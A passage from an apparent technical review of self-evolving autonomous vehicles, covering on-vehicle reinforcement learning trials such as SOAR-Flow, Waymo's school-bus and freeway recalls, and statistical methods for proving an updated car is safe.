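- At around 50,000 steps it met more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate rose sharply. It had fallen again by 60,000.
- By 80,000 steps, after about 2.2 hours, the vehicle completed the route without help.

The vehicle had already learned to steer, but its need for human help rose again at 50,000 steps because the earlier practice had done little to prepare it for traffic. After training, it also drove on a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy intersection.

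The paper plots the takeover rate on the campus but gives neither the number of takeovers nor a safety cost for the vehicle. It reports these figures only for the MetaDrive simulator, where each collision adds one point to the safety cost. A human controlled the simulated car for 14,800 of the 50,000 training steps, and the average safety cost was 32. When a human drove all 50,000 steps, the cost was 23. Learning under human supervision thus caused about 40 percent more collisions than human driving, but the same type of algorithm without a supervisor had nearly 12 times as many collisions per step as the supervised one.

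A supervisor thus reduces the danger of exploration but does not remove it. The comparison is rough, because people may drive less carefully in a simulator, where they can't get hurt.

### SOAR-Flow: safe driving that teaches nothing

In a 2026 system called SOAR-Flow, Li and colleagues used the barrier-based filter described earlier to correct the vehicle automatically. A filter can react faster than a person and does not get tired. But their main finding is that a policy can drive safely with a filter correcting it and still not learn to drive in a way that requires fewer corrections.

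This happens because the vehicle never experiences the results of actions that the filter replaces. If the policy proposes to pass an obstacle too closely and the filter substitutes a wider path, the vehicle passes safely and the reward is credited to the wider path. The close pass never has a bad outcome, so its estimated value can stay too high and the policy can keep proposing it.

In simulation, Li and colleagues started with a policy that had only imitated recorded driving. It needed corrections in 3.3 percent of steps with the filter on, and completed 70 percent of drives safely with the filter off. After a million steps of further learning from reward alone, the correction rate was 37 percent and the success rate without the filter was 42 percent. Another learning method, Cal-QL, raised the success rate from 70 to 88 percent but also raised the correction rate from 3.3 to 5.3 percent,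 which shows that a policy can get better at driving and still rely more on the filter.

SOAR-Flow trains its policy on the corrections. The policy turns random numbers into a target position for the vehicle. When the filter rejects a target, training replays the same random numbers and adjusts the network so that its output is closer to the corrected target. In simulation, the correction rate was 0.7 percent with this training and 5.0 percent without it.

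A second network predicts how much the policy will rely on the filter later. If ι is 1 for a corrected step and 0 otherwise, it estimates

P = (1 − γ)(ι₀ + γι₁ + γ²ι₂ + …).

P is 1 if the filter corrects every step and 0 if it corrects none. With γ at 0.9, a path that leads to corrections five, six and seven steps later has a P of 0.16. The policy chooses the path with the lower P when expected rewards are similar. This matters between consecutive bends, where a poor exit from the first may not need a correction until later. Without the predictor, the correction rate was 2.0 percent.

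As predicted reliance falls, SOAR-Flow gives less weight to both lessons, because the filter's choices are safe but not always efficient, and a policy that kept copying them could not improve on them. A separate adjustment keeps the value estimates in line with the returns from recorded drives, so new training is less likely to degrade what the policy already does well.

### Results with the filter on and off

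For the physical trial, a human driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing obstacles, 12 on each side. The vehicle first learned to imitate these, then trained on two tasks with the filter on. In one task, an obstacle blocked one of the two sides, and in the other, the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. A third task, a right-angled bend with two obstacles, was not used in training.

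The table compares SOAR-Flow with a fixed controller, the policy before online learning, and a simpler online method. The fixed controller always used the filter. For the learned policies, "filter off" removes the safety corrections but keeps the controller that steers towards the target.

| | Fixed controller | Imitation only | Simpler online method | SOAR-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked side: success, filter off | 100% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
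| Blocked side: correction rate, filter on | – | 4.31% | 2.46% | 0.68% |
| Figure of eight: success, filter off | 95% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Figure of eight: time in seconds | 16.72 | 18.21 | 15.96 | 15.36 |
| Figure of eight: smallest clearance in metres | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| New bend: success, filter off | 85% | 55% | 90% | 95% |

Online learning helped. On the new bend, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and the imitation policy in 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the figure of eight, the vehicle was 8 percent faster than with the fixed controller and kept slightly more clearance, so learning improved both speed and safety.

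SOAR-Flow's advantage over the simpler method is less certain, because it is only one or two runs out of 20 in each task. One failure in 20 is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 22 percent. The correction rates are better evidence of a difference, because they are based on many decisions in every run.

The filter corrected even the final policy, which made ten decisions per second, about once every 15 seconds on average. But the policy completed all 20 runs of the same task without the filter, so most of these corrections probably weren't needed to prevent a collision. This fits the earlier finding that filters also block safe actions.

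### How close the trials came to ordinary traffic

The three trials differ in how much they reveal about their conditions:

| | Wayve, 2018 | H-DSAC, 2025 | SOAR-Flow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 10 km/h | No figure | No figure for the vehicle |
| Site | 250 m of private road | Campus roads | Obstacle courses, no location given |
| Surrounding traffic | None in the task | Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | None described |
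| Runs | 11 training episodes for the best version | One continuous training period, number of tests unknown | 20 tests per task |
| Who could stop the vehicle | Safety driver | Human driver | Filter, no person named |

H-DSAC's campus drive seems to be the closest that published research from 2025 and 2026 has come to on-vehicle learning in public traffic, though a company could have gone further without publishing it. Even at an average of 20 km/h, its 100,000 steps would cover only about 56 kilometres, far too little to estimate how often such a vehicle would crash.

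On-vehicle learning can also be much more continuous than in these trials. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) updated a policy's weights at every time step while a one-tenth-scale car followed a line. This lets the car adapt immediately, but each version of the policy lasts only a moment, so nobody can test it before it controls the car. The method penalises large departures from the original weights to keep the policy from overfitting to one environment. This penalty doesn't guarantee safe driving, because a small change in weights can still change an important decision.

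*OPTED* (2026) fine-tunes a policy in closed loop on recorded real scenes instead of on the road. Its main aim is to avoid the computation needed to generate new camera images for every exploratory step.

### Judging improvement without the teacher

In trials where the car learns from takeovers, the same person often provides both the training data and the evidence of progress. A falling takeover rate may mean that the car drives better, or that the driver has got used to it and waits longer before stepping in.

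Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, tested an update in a way that avoids this problem. They used a full-size electric van limited to 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), whose policy had learned in simulation, not on the vehicle. In each pair of drives, the van used the old policy and the new one in random order, and neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which was which. The score was the share of the route that the van completed before the first intervention.

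On a 144-metre route with a left curve, the new policy got further in all six pairs. If the two policies were equally good, the new one would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing this. The improvement is therefore probably real, but six pairs are too few to estimate its size well. Neither policy completed the route, so the improvement did not make the new one good enough to use.

Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge would not be enough if it assessed updates only under the conditions used during learning. In their simulated driving tests, even a judge that made no errors under those conditions would have kept 8 of 15 updates that made driving worse in an unfamiliar city. A car that learns one campus route could likewise improve on that route and get worse elsewhere.

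### The cost of a person at the wheel

Small supervised trials show that a vehicle can learn simple skills within minutes or hours, despite real sensors, delays and tyres. In SOAR-Flow, some of this learning carried over to a new layout. But the training was short, and SOAR-Flow alternated between its two tasks, which makes forgetting less likely. These trials can't show whether a vehicle would keep its abilities through months of learning in changing traffic.

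Human supervision works partly because the car is moving slowly. At 10 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops the car in about 3.5 metres. At 50 km/h, the same driver needs about 33 metres. A trial in faster traffic would have to restrict exploration more tightly or rely on a filter that acts before the driver can.

Supervision also takes a lot of time because someone has to watch even when the car needs no help. If the driver in the campus trial had controlled the vehicle for the same share of steps as in simulation, they would have driven for about 50 minutes and watched for almost two hours. For the car that needs a takeover every 1,000 kilometres, collecting ten takeovers at 30 km/h would require more than 330 hours of supervision. The driver would go about 33 hours between interventions and might not be attentive enough to make the next one in time.

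## Deployed fleets: what software updates have fixed and missed

A large fleet can drive as far in half an hour as a single supervised test car does in hundreds of hours. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At this scale even rare mistakes turn up, and Waymo has had to describe several in recall reports.

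### From an event on the road to a new release

Waymo described its process most fully in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which deals with cars that passed stopped school buses. People make the decisions at almost every stage:

1. Field monitoring picks out events in which a car behaved badly.
2. Engineers investigate a type of event that has become more frequent, look for the cause and write a change to the software.
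3. A Field Safety Committee decides whether the change can wait for the next regular release or should go out sooner as a hotfix.
4. After validation, Waymo installs the new version on a growing share of the fleet.
5. A Safety Board decides whether the fault requires a recall.

Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 followed the release route to self-evolution. In each one, the company issued new software, limited where the cars could drive, or did both. No remedy relied on a car adjusting its own network while in service. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles and knows which software version each one carries, so it can update the whole fleet without dealer visits. However, it did not describe the tests behind the "successful validation" of the school-bus hotfix, so outsiders can judge the fix only by its results on the road.

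### A fault that arrived with an update

Since before 2025, Waymo has designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

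This differs from the forgetting seen in retrained planners, because the rule about priority vehicles had not changed. The new predictions triggered it in the wrong place. Tests of prediction accuracy alone might have shown an improvement.

The main events, from Waymo's recall report except where another source is named, were:

- On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's monitoring flagged the event, and the company later identified it as the first known case. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. These may be the same event, although the descriptions differ.
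- On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a media report about Atlanta.
- On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it on all affected cars.
- On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested. Topka directs NHTSA's defect investigations. The district had documented 19 violations.
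- On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall. It considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).
- On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.
- On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate.

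The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known case. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles on the faulty release. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 citations related to the fault, or about one citation per 1.3 million miles.

Events this rare are hard to detect in a staged release. If a company first installs a new version on 5 percent of such a fleet, and those cars drive 100,000 miles a week, it would wait about 13 weeks on average for the first citation. Monitoring finds more events than the police do, but someone has to know what to look for.

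The same calculation applies to the hotfix. If Waymo installed it at an even pace over those 12 days, the updated cars drove about 1.7 million miles before the rollout was complete. Even if the hotfix changed nothing, the chance of those cars covering that distance without a citation was more than one in four. A rollout without citations was therefore weak evidence that the hotfix worked.

### After the fix

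The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, the first vehicle there to do so. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

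The hotfix had addressed a fault in which the car wrongly determined that it was in the way. In this incident, the car was uncertain and requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer. The danger to a child is the same in both cases, and a count of violations doesn't distinguish between them. The incident also shows that a takeover problem seen in the simulations occurs in real traffic, since a human replaced a safe action with an unsafe one. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped.

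By late January, the Austin district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA later found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished the fix (NHTSA filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). In its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

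That majority could not have come from the Austin figures available in January. The district had documented 19 of its 23 violations by 24 November, one week after the rollout ended. NHTSA must have counted later incidents, incidents elsewhere, or cases that Waymo reported. The filing marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, so the public can't tell which of these NHTSA included.

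Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the update did not end the problem. It may still have reduced the rate of violations, since the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. For example, if the fleet committed 30 violations in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 40 in the next 30 school weeks, most violations would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 60 percent. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per mile would have fallen further. But if NHTSA's later incidents happened mostly in the first few weeks, the fix may have done very little. NHTSA could settle the question by publishing the incident dates and the fleet's mileage.

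In a reply quoted by Bot Mutiny, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course, with more rounds. The company first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*).

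In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

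Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning to the freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

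The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, and again on 9 November, when there were three more, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, pointed to three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, also lists a car that tried to get past a highway patrol cruiser performing a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, Rivers reports.

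In mid-November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic.

The second of these, separate from the freeway problem, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. In this case, as in the school-bus cases, the car had trouble staying stopped, so a test that ends when the car stops would miss both faults.

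Reports of the November recalls give different vehicle counts. The Machine Record cites one that gives 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because 3,871 is the number in the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls also cover the sixth.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Generation | First response |
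|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Fifth | Hotfix |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth | Limits on roads and weather |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Fifth | Limits on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | Withdrawal from freeways |
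| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for a person directing traffic | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth | Software update |

The two freeway recalls largely concern the same behaviour. The Burlingame cars drove into construction zones, which the June update was meant to prevent, and the DMV based its ban on "recurring incursions" of this kind. But the November recall has a wider scope. A lane can be closed without construction, and a rolling police roadblock has no cones or signs for the software to recognise.

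The cause may also differ. The listed incidents begin 14 weeks after Waymo returned to the freeways. Perhaps the June update handled the closures the cars encountered over the summer but failed on a new layout in the autumn. A later release might have undone part of the June update, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Or the cars may have driven more freeway miles at night, when crews often close lanes. The incident dates fit all three explanations. To tell which is right, engineers would have to run each software version on recordings of the same closures, and only Waymo has the software and the recordings.

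### Giving up part of the service

Waymo's quickest safety measure has been to stop driving in certain places. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated system may operate its *operational design domain*, which by NHTSA's definition can include limits on geography, time of day, weather and type of road. California's DMV must approve these conditions. Waymo attached a map of its approved area, dated 21 November 2025, to a filing with another state regulator.

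An operator can restrict where its cars drive before anyone understands the fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May. By comparison, the school-bus hotfix reached the last car 18 days after the committee's decision.

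Keeping the cars off freeways resembles a safety filter that masks actions, except that it removes whole roads. The guarantee is unusually simple and needs no model of other drivers, because a car that never enters a freeway can't hit a worker there. But passengers who would have gone by freeway may now take a longer route on streets with pedestrians and cyclists, or go with a human driver. Whether total risk falls depends on how the risk of those trips compares with that of the freeway trips they replace.

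A company can keep a restriction narrow only if it can predict where the danger will be. It can map planned construction zones and check the forecast for heavy rain. But a police roadblock can form anywhere within seconds, so a company that wants to rule out that risk has to avoid all freeways, which reduces service far more than avoiding a few ramps in Phoenix.

It also reduces the driving experience gained, but less than it might seem. California's ban applies to driverless operation, so Waymo could presumably still collect data and test a fix with a person at the wheel, though more slowly.

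Waymo did not use this method for school buses, although districts in Atlanta and Austin asked it to stop offering rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, according to Education Week. Such a pause would have prevented the incident of 12 January, which happened at 7:55 a.m. It would also have taken the cars off the road at busy times to prevent a fault that Waymo believed it had already fixed. That belief was premature, given how little a 12-day rollout could show, and a pause of a few weeks during school hours would have been reasonable while Waymo checked whether the fix worked.

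Regulators can go further than a partial ban. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver. Withdrawing both permits removes the risk from driverless operation, but it also prevents the company from improving its cars in driverless service.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Despite these faults, Waymo's crash record looks very good. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that Waymo's safety chief, while announcing the school-bus recall in December 2025, claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is a reduction of about 92 percent.

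These comparisons set crashes per mile against a rate for human drivers. The mileage is no longer small, since Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in California alone under its deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly. The human rate is harder to establish because it has to come from similar roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the fair benchmark changes each time Waymo starts or stops using them. Waymo says its benchmarks are "statistically comparable", Claims Journal reports, but the company chose them and has an interest in the result. Still, the 95 percent gap is wide enough that if the true human rate on Waymo's roads were only half the benchmark, the reduction would be 90 percent.

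The recalls are consistent with these figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the faults involving school buses and closed freeway lanes, so those incidents don't add to a crash rate. A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still drive past a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the software.

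For a self-evolving system, the main weakness of the comparison is that it pools many software versions. Cars running the August 2025 release drove about 16 million of the roughly 136 million miles that Waymo's fleet had covered by mid-November. If Waymo's serious crash rate were otherwise 5 percent of the human rate, and that release doubled it to 10 percent, the overall reduction would fall from 95 percent to 94.4 percent, a change nobody would notice. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on average, but almost no evidence about whether the latest update made them better or worse.

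A fleet's mistakes also come in clusters, because every car runs the same software. Seven cars entered the Bay Area construction zones on one day, which is closer to one mistake repeated seven times than to seven independent mistakes. Had workers been standing in that lane, a single fault could have caused several serious crashes in one night, and a record without such a night is little help in estimating how likely one is. Calculations that treat each mile as a separate trial therefore understate the uncertainty about rare disasters, even when they are based on 100 million miles.

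Crash statistics leave out details needed to judge a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA noted when it opened an investigation that the child had minor injuries. The crash counts as one pedestrian injury in the statistics. To improve the next release, developers need to know whether a careful driver would have passed that row of cars more slowly, which requires reconstructing the scene.

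### Faults that someone happened to record

The school-bus fault came to public attention because illegal passes of school buses are unusually likely to be recorded. Austin's school buses have stop-arm cameras that film any vehicle that passes, and the district reports violations to the police. In Atlanta, a pass was caught on video. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had one incident on file, which came from the news, and none from the manufacturer. The agency inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had likely happened before, and within weeks Austin's records showed that they had.

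Most people whom a robotaxi inconveniences or frightens have no camera and no district office to send a recording to. If a software update made the cars pass cyclists a little too closely, there would be no citation and probably no crash for a long time. The cars' sensors would record every pass, but the recordings help only if the monitoring software flags close passes. A fault that the designers did not think to look for can therefore spread to thousands of cars while the data that would reveal it sits unexamined on the company's servers.

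## Statistics and rules: how much evidence an updated system needs

A new software version starts with no driving record of its own. If it drives a million miles without a serious crash, it may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have one. Statisticians can calculate how many miles it would take to tell the difference, but measuring the risk of death takes more miles than most software versions will ever drive.

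### Miles without an event

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). A test should give a car this dangerous only a 5 percent chance of passing, so

e^(−rn) = 0.05, and therefore n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which gives 303 million. As human drivers get safer, a car has to drive further to show that it matches them.

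A car no better than human drivers would fail this test 95 percent of the time, but passing does not mean that a car is 95 percent likely to be safe. A car twice as safe as human drivers would also usually fail, because it has only a 22 percent chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent.

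A company that updates its cars also wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version's reported crash rate is the same as that of human drivers, 190 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures, and the update raises it by a fifth. Each version would have to drive about 180 million miles for the company to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in autumn 2025, that would take 90 weeks per version. Detecting a doubling of the crash rate would take about 10 million miles per version, or five weeks.

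### Why an update cannot inherit the old miles

The formula assumes that the rate is the same in every mile. A new policy may have a different rate, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to be done on the same software version. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) notes that, under the recommended statistical methods, any change to the system or its surroundings cancels the earlier evidence.

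This may seem too strict for a car with a separate safety monitor that never changes. Engineers could measure once what share of dangerous situations the monitor fails to resolve, then multiply that share by the rate at which each new policy gets into danger. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this shortcut in CARLA in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved a learning policy at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 simulated trips, with and without a monitor that brakes for obstacles.

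In heavy vehicle traffic, one later version crashed 0.51 times per kilometre on its own, compared with 0.69 for an earlier version. With the monitor, however, the later version crashed more often, 0.204 times per kilometre compared with 0.173. The monitor prevented 75 percent of the earlier version's crashes but only 60 percent of the later one's, because the policy had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and the remaining ones were harder. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the shortcut would have underestimated the later version's crash rate by 39 percent.

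The simulated car was extremely unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common. But their example shows that an operator can't assume they never happen. The proofs for safety filters don't rule out such reversals, because a new policy may more often get into situations where the proofs' assumptions fail.

Continuous learning makes it even harder to gather enough evidence. If a fleet of 3,000 cars drives two million miles a week, each car drives about 650. If every car learned separately, each would have its own policy, and a single car would need 8,000 years to drive 272 million miles even if its policy stopped changing. Sharing one new policy across the fleet every night would help, but each version would still drive only about 290,000 miles before being replaced. A version that injured people as often as human drivers do would have an 80 percent chance of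 completing its one day without a reported injury.

### Carrying over part of the confidence

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Bayesian inference* uses this knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible crash rate, then revises these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when the data contain no crashes.

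*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others have developed, asks an assessor for only one or two statements that they can defend. It then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits these statements and takes the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example. An assessor is 90 percent confident that a car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the goal or is about as dangerous as a human driver. After n miles without a death, the confidence is

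0.9·e^(−εn) / (0.9·e^(−εn) + 0.1·e^(−pn)),

where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1. After 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and a car at the human rate has a 47 percent chance. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds by 2.1, which is just enough. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles, more than in RAND's calculation.

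Under this method, a single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method uses the least favourable assumption, which after a death is that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect. The death is therefore strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

For an update, the assessor adds a second statement, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has already driven its 69 million clean miles. The new version then needs the following:

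| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the formula requires about 160 million new miles however far the old version has driven. If the assessor were 90 percent confident in the new version itself, it would need only 69 million miles, with no help from its predecessor. Here, though, the assessor's only link to the new version is the belief that it is probably no worse. In the least favourable case, the remaining 20 percent of doubt falls entirely on the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is as dangerous as a human driver. More clean miles with the old version can't reduce that doubt, since an almost perfect car would have a clean record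 anyway.

With these numbers, no amount of old driving can make new miles unnecessary if φ is below 95.5 percent. At 99 percent, about 93 million old miles are enough. But if the risks are independent, an assessor who is 99 percent sure of each update can be only 95.1 percent sure of five in a row. That is below the required 95.5 percent, so a car that updates itself every night would need new miles within a week.

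The assessor also needs grounds for being 99 percent confident. Retraining alone does not provide them, because in the nuPlan experiments by Li and colleagues, no update measurably beat the deployed checkpoint and many were much worse. Comparing an update with the deployed checkpoint on thousands of scenarios might justify that confidence, but only for that update.

Some changes deserve more trust. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider updates that should be no worse *however safe the old version was*, such as adding an independent monitor that can only make the car stop. This stronger assumption removes the strange result. As the old version's clean record grows, confidence in the new version rises towards φ, so an assessor who is 99 percent sure of the change can become almost 99 percent confident in the new version before it drives any miles. A retrained network doesn't meet this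 assumption, because training can change what the car does in any situation.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the latest paper in this line, keeps the software fixed and changes the season. Given 90 percent confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves to future work the case a self-evolving car faces, in which both the software and the surroundings change.

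### Promising less

An operator may not need to prove a lifetime crash rate before starting the next stage of a rollout. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much longer a fleet can probably run without an accident caused by its driving system. If an assessor is 92 percent confident that the system has no dangerous faults, any period without such an accident justifies 95 percent confidence in another five times as long.

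This is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet uses it up sooner. After one year, a fleet of constant size could run for another five years, but a fleet that started from nothing and keeps growing at a steady rate could run for only about another year and five months. A company could use this calculation to decide how fast to install a new release.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation holds only between upgrades, unless the operator can show that an upgrade did not reduce safety. A single accident also removes all the confidence gained. Because it is hard to be 92 percent sure that a complex car on public roads has no dangerous faults, they see the method as suited mainly to simple vehicles in places such as mines, and to the first months of a test fleet on the road.

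### Counting more frequent events

Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths. With RAND's figures of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the basic formula requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Near misses, hard braking and takeovers are even more frequent.

This approach assumes that the ratio between the proxy and the serious event stays the same after an update. Suppose that one near miss in 1,000 used to end in a death. An update halves the number of near misses, but one in 400 of those that remain is now fatal. The proxy has improved by 50 percent while the death rate has risen by 25 percent. Similarly, the simulated car with the braking monitor had fewer dangerous situations but more crashes.

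Takeovers by safety drivers are a particularly poor proxy for safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted a model of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data. In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan test programmes, but not to support safety claims. As in the supervised trials, a falling takeover rate may only mean that drivers trust the system more, and a steady trend over past updates does not guarantee that the next update will follow it.

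Even counting the events correctly is difficult. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been necessary or a false alarm. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which requires a model of how other drivers would have reacted. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

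### Speeding up rare events in simulation

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations common in a simulator, then corrects for how rare they are in traffic. Suppose that another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles. Engineers simulate 1,000 such cut-ins, and the car crashes in five. The estimated rate of these crashes is

5/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.0000005 per mile,

or 50 per 100 million miles. On the road, the car would have to drive about 10 million miles to meet as many cut-ins. Engineers can repeat the test for every update, which makes it the fastest of these methods for a system that changes often.

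The result depends on the simulated cars behaving like real ones and on the frequency being right. An update can change that frequency, because other drivers cut in more often when a car leaves larger gaps. If cut-ins double and engineers keep the old figure, they will underestimate the risk by half. The estimate also omits situations that nobody has thought to simulate, however dangerous they are, and an open environment will always contain some. According to Salako and Muhammad, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

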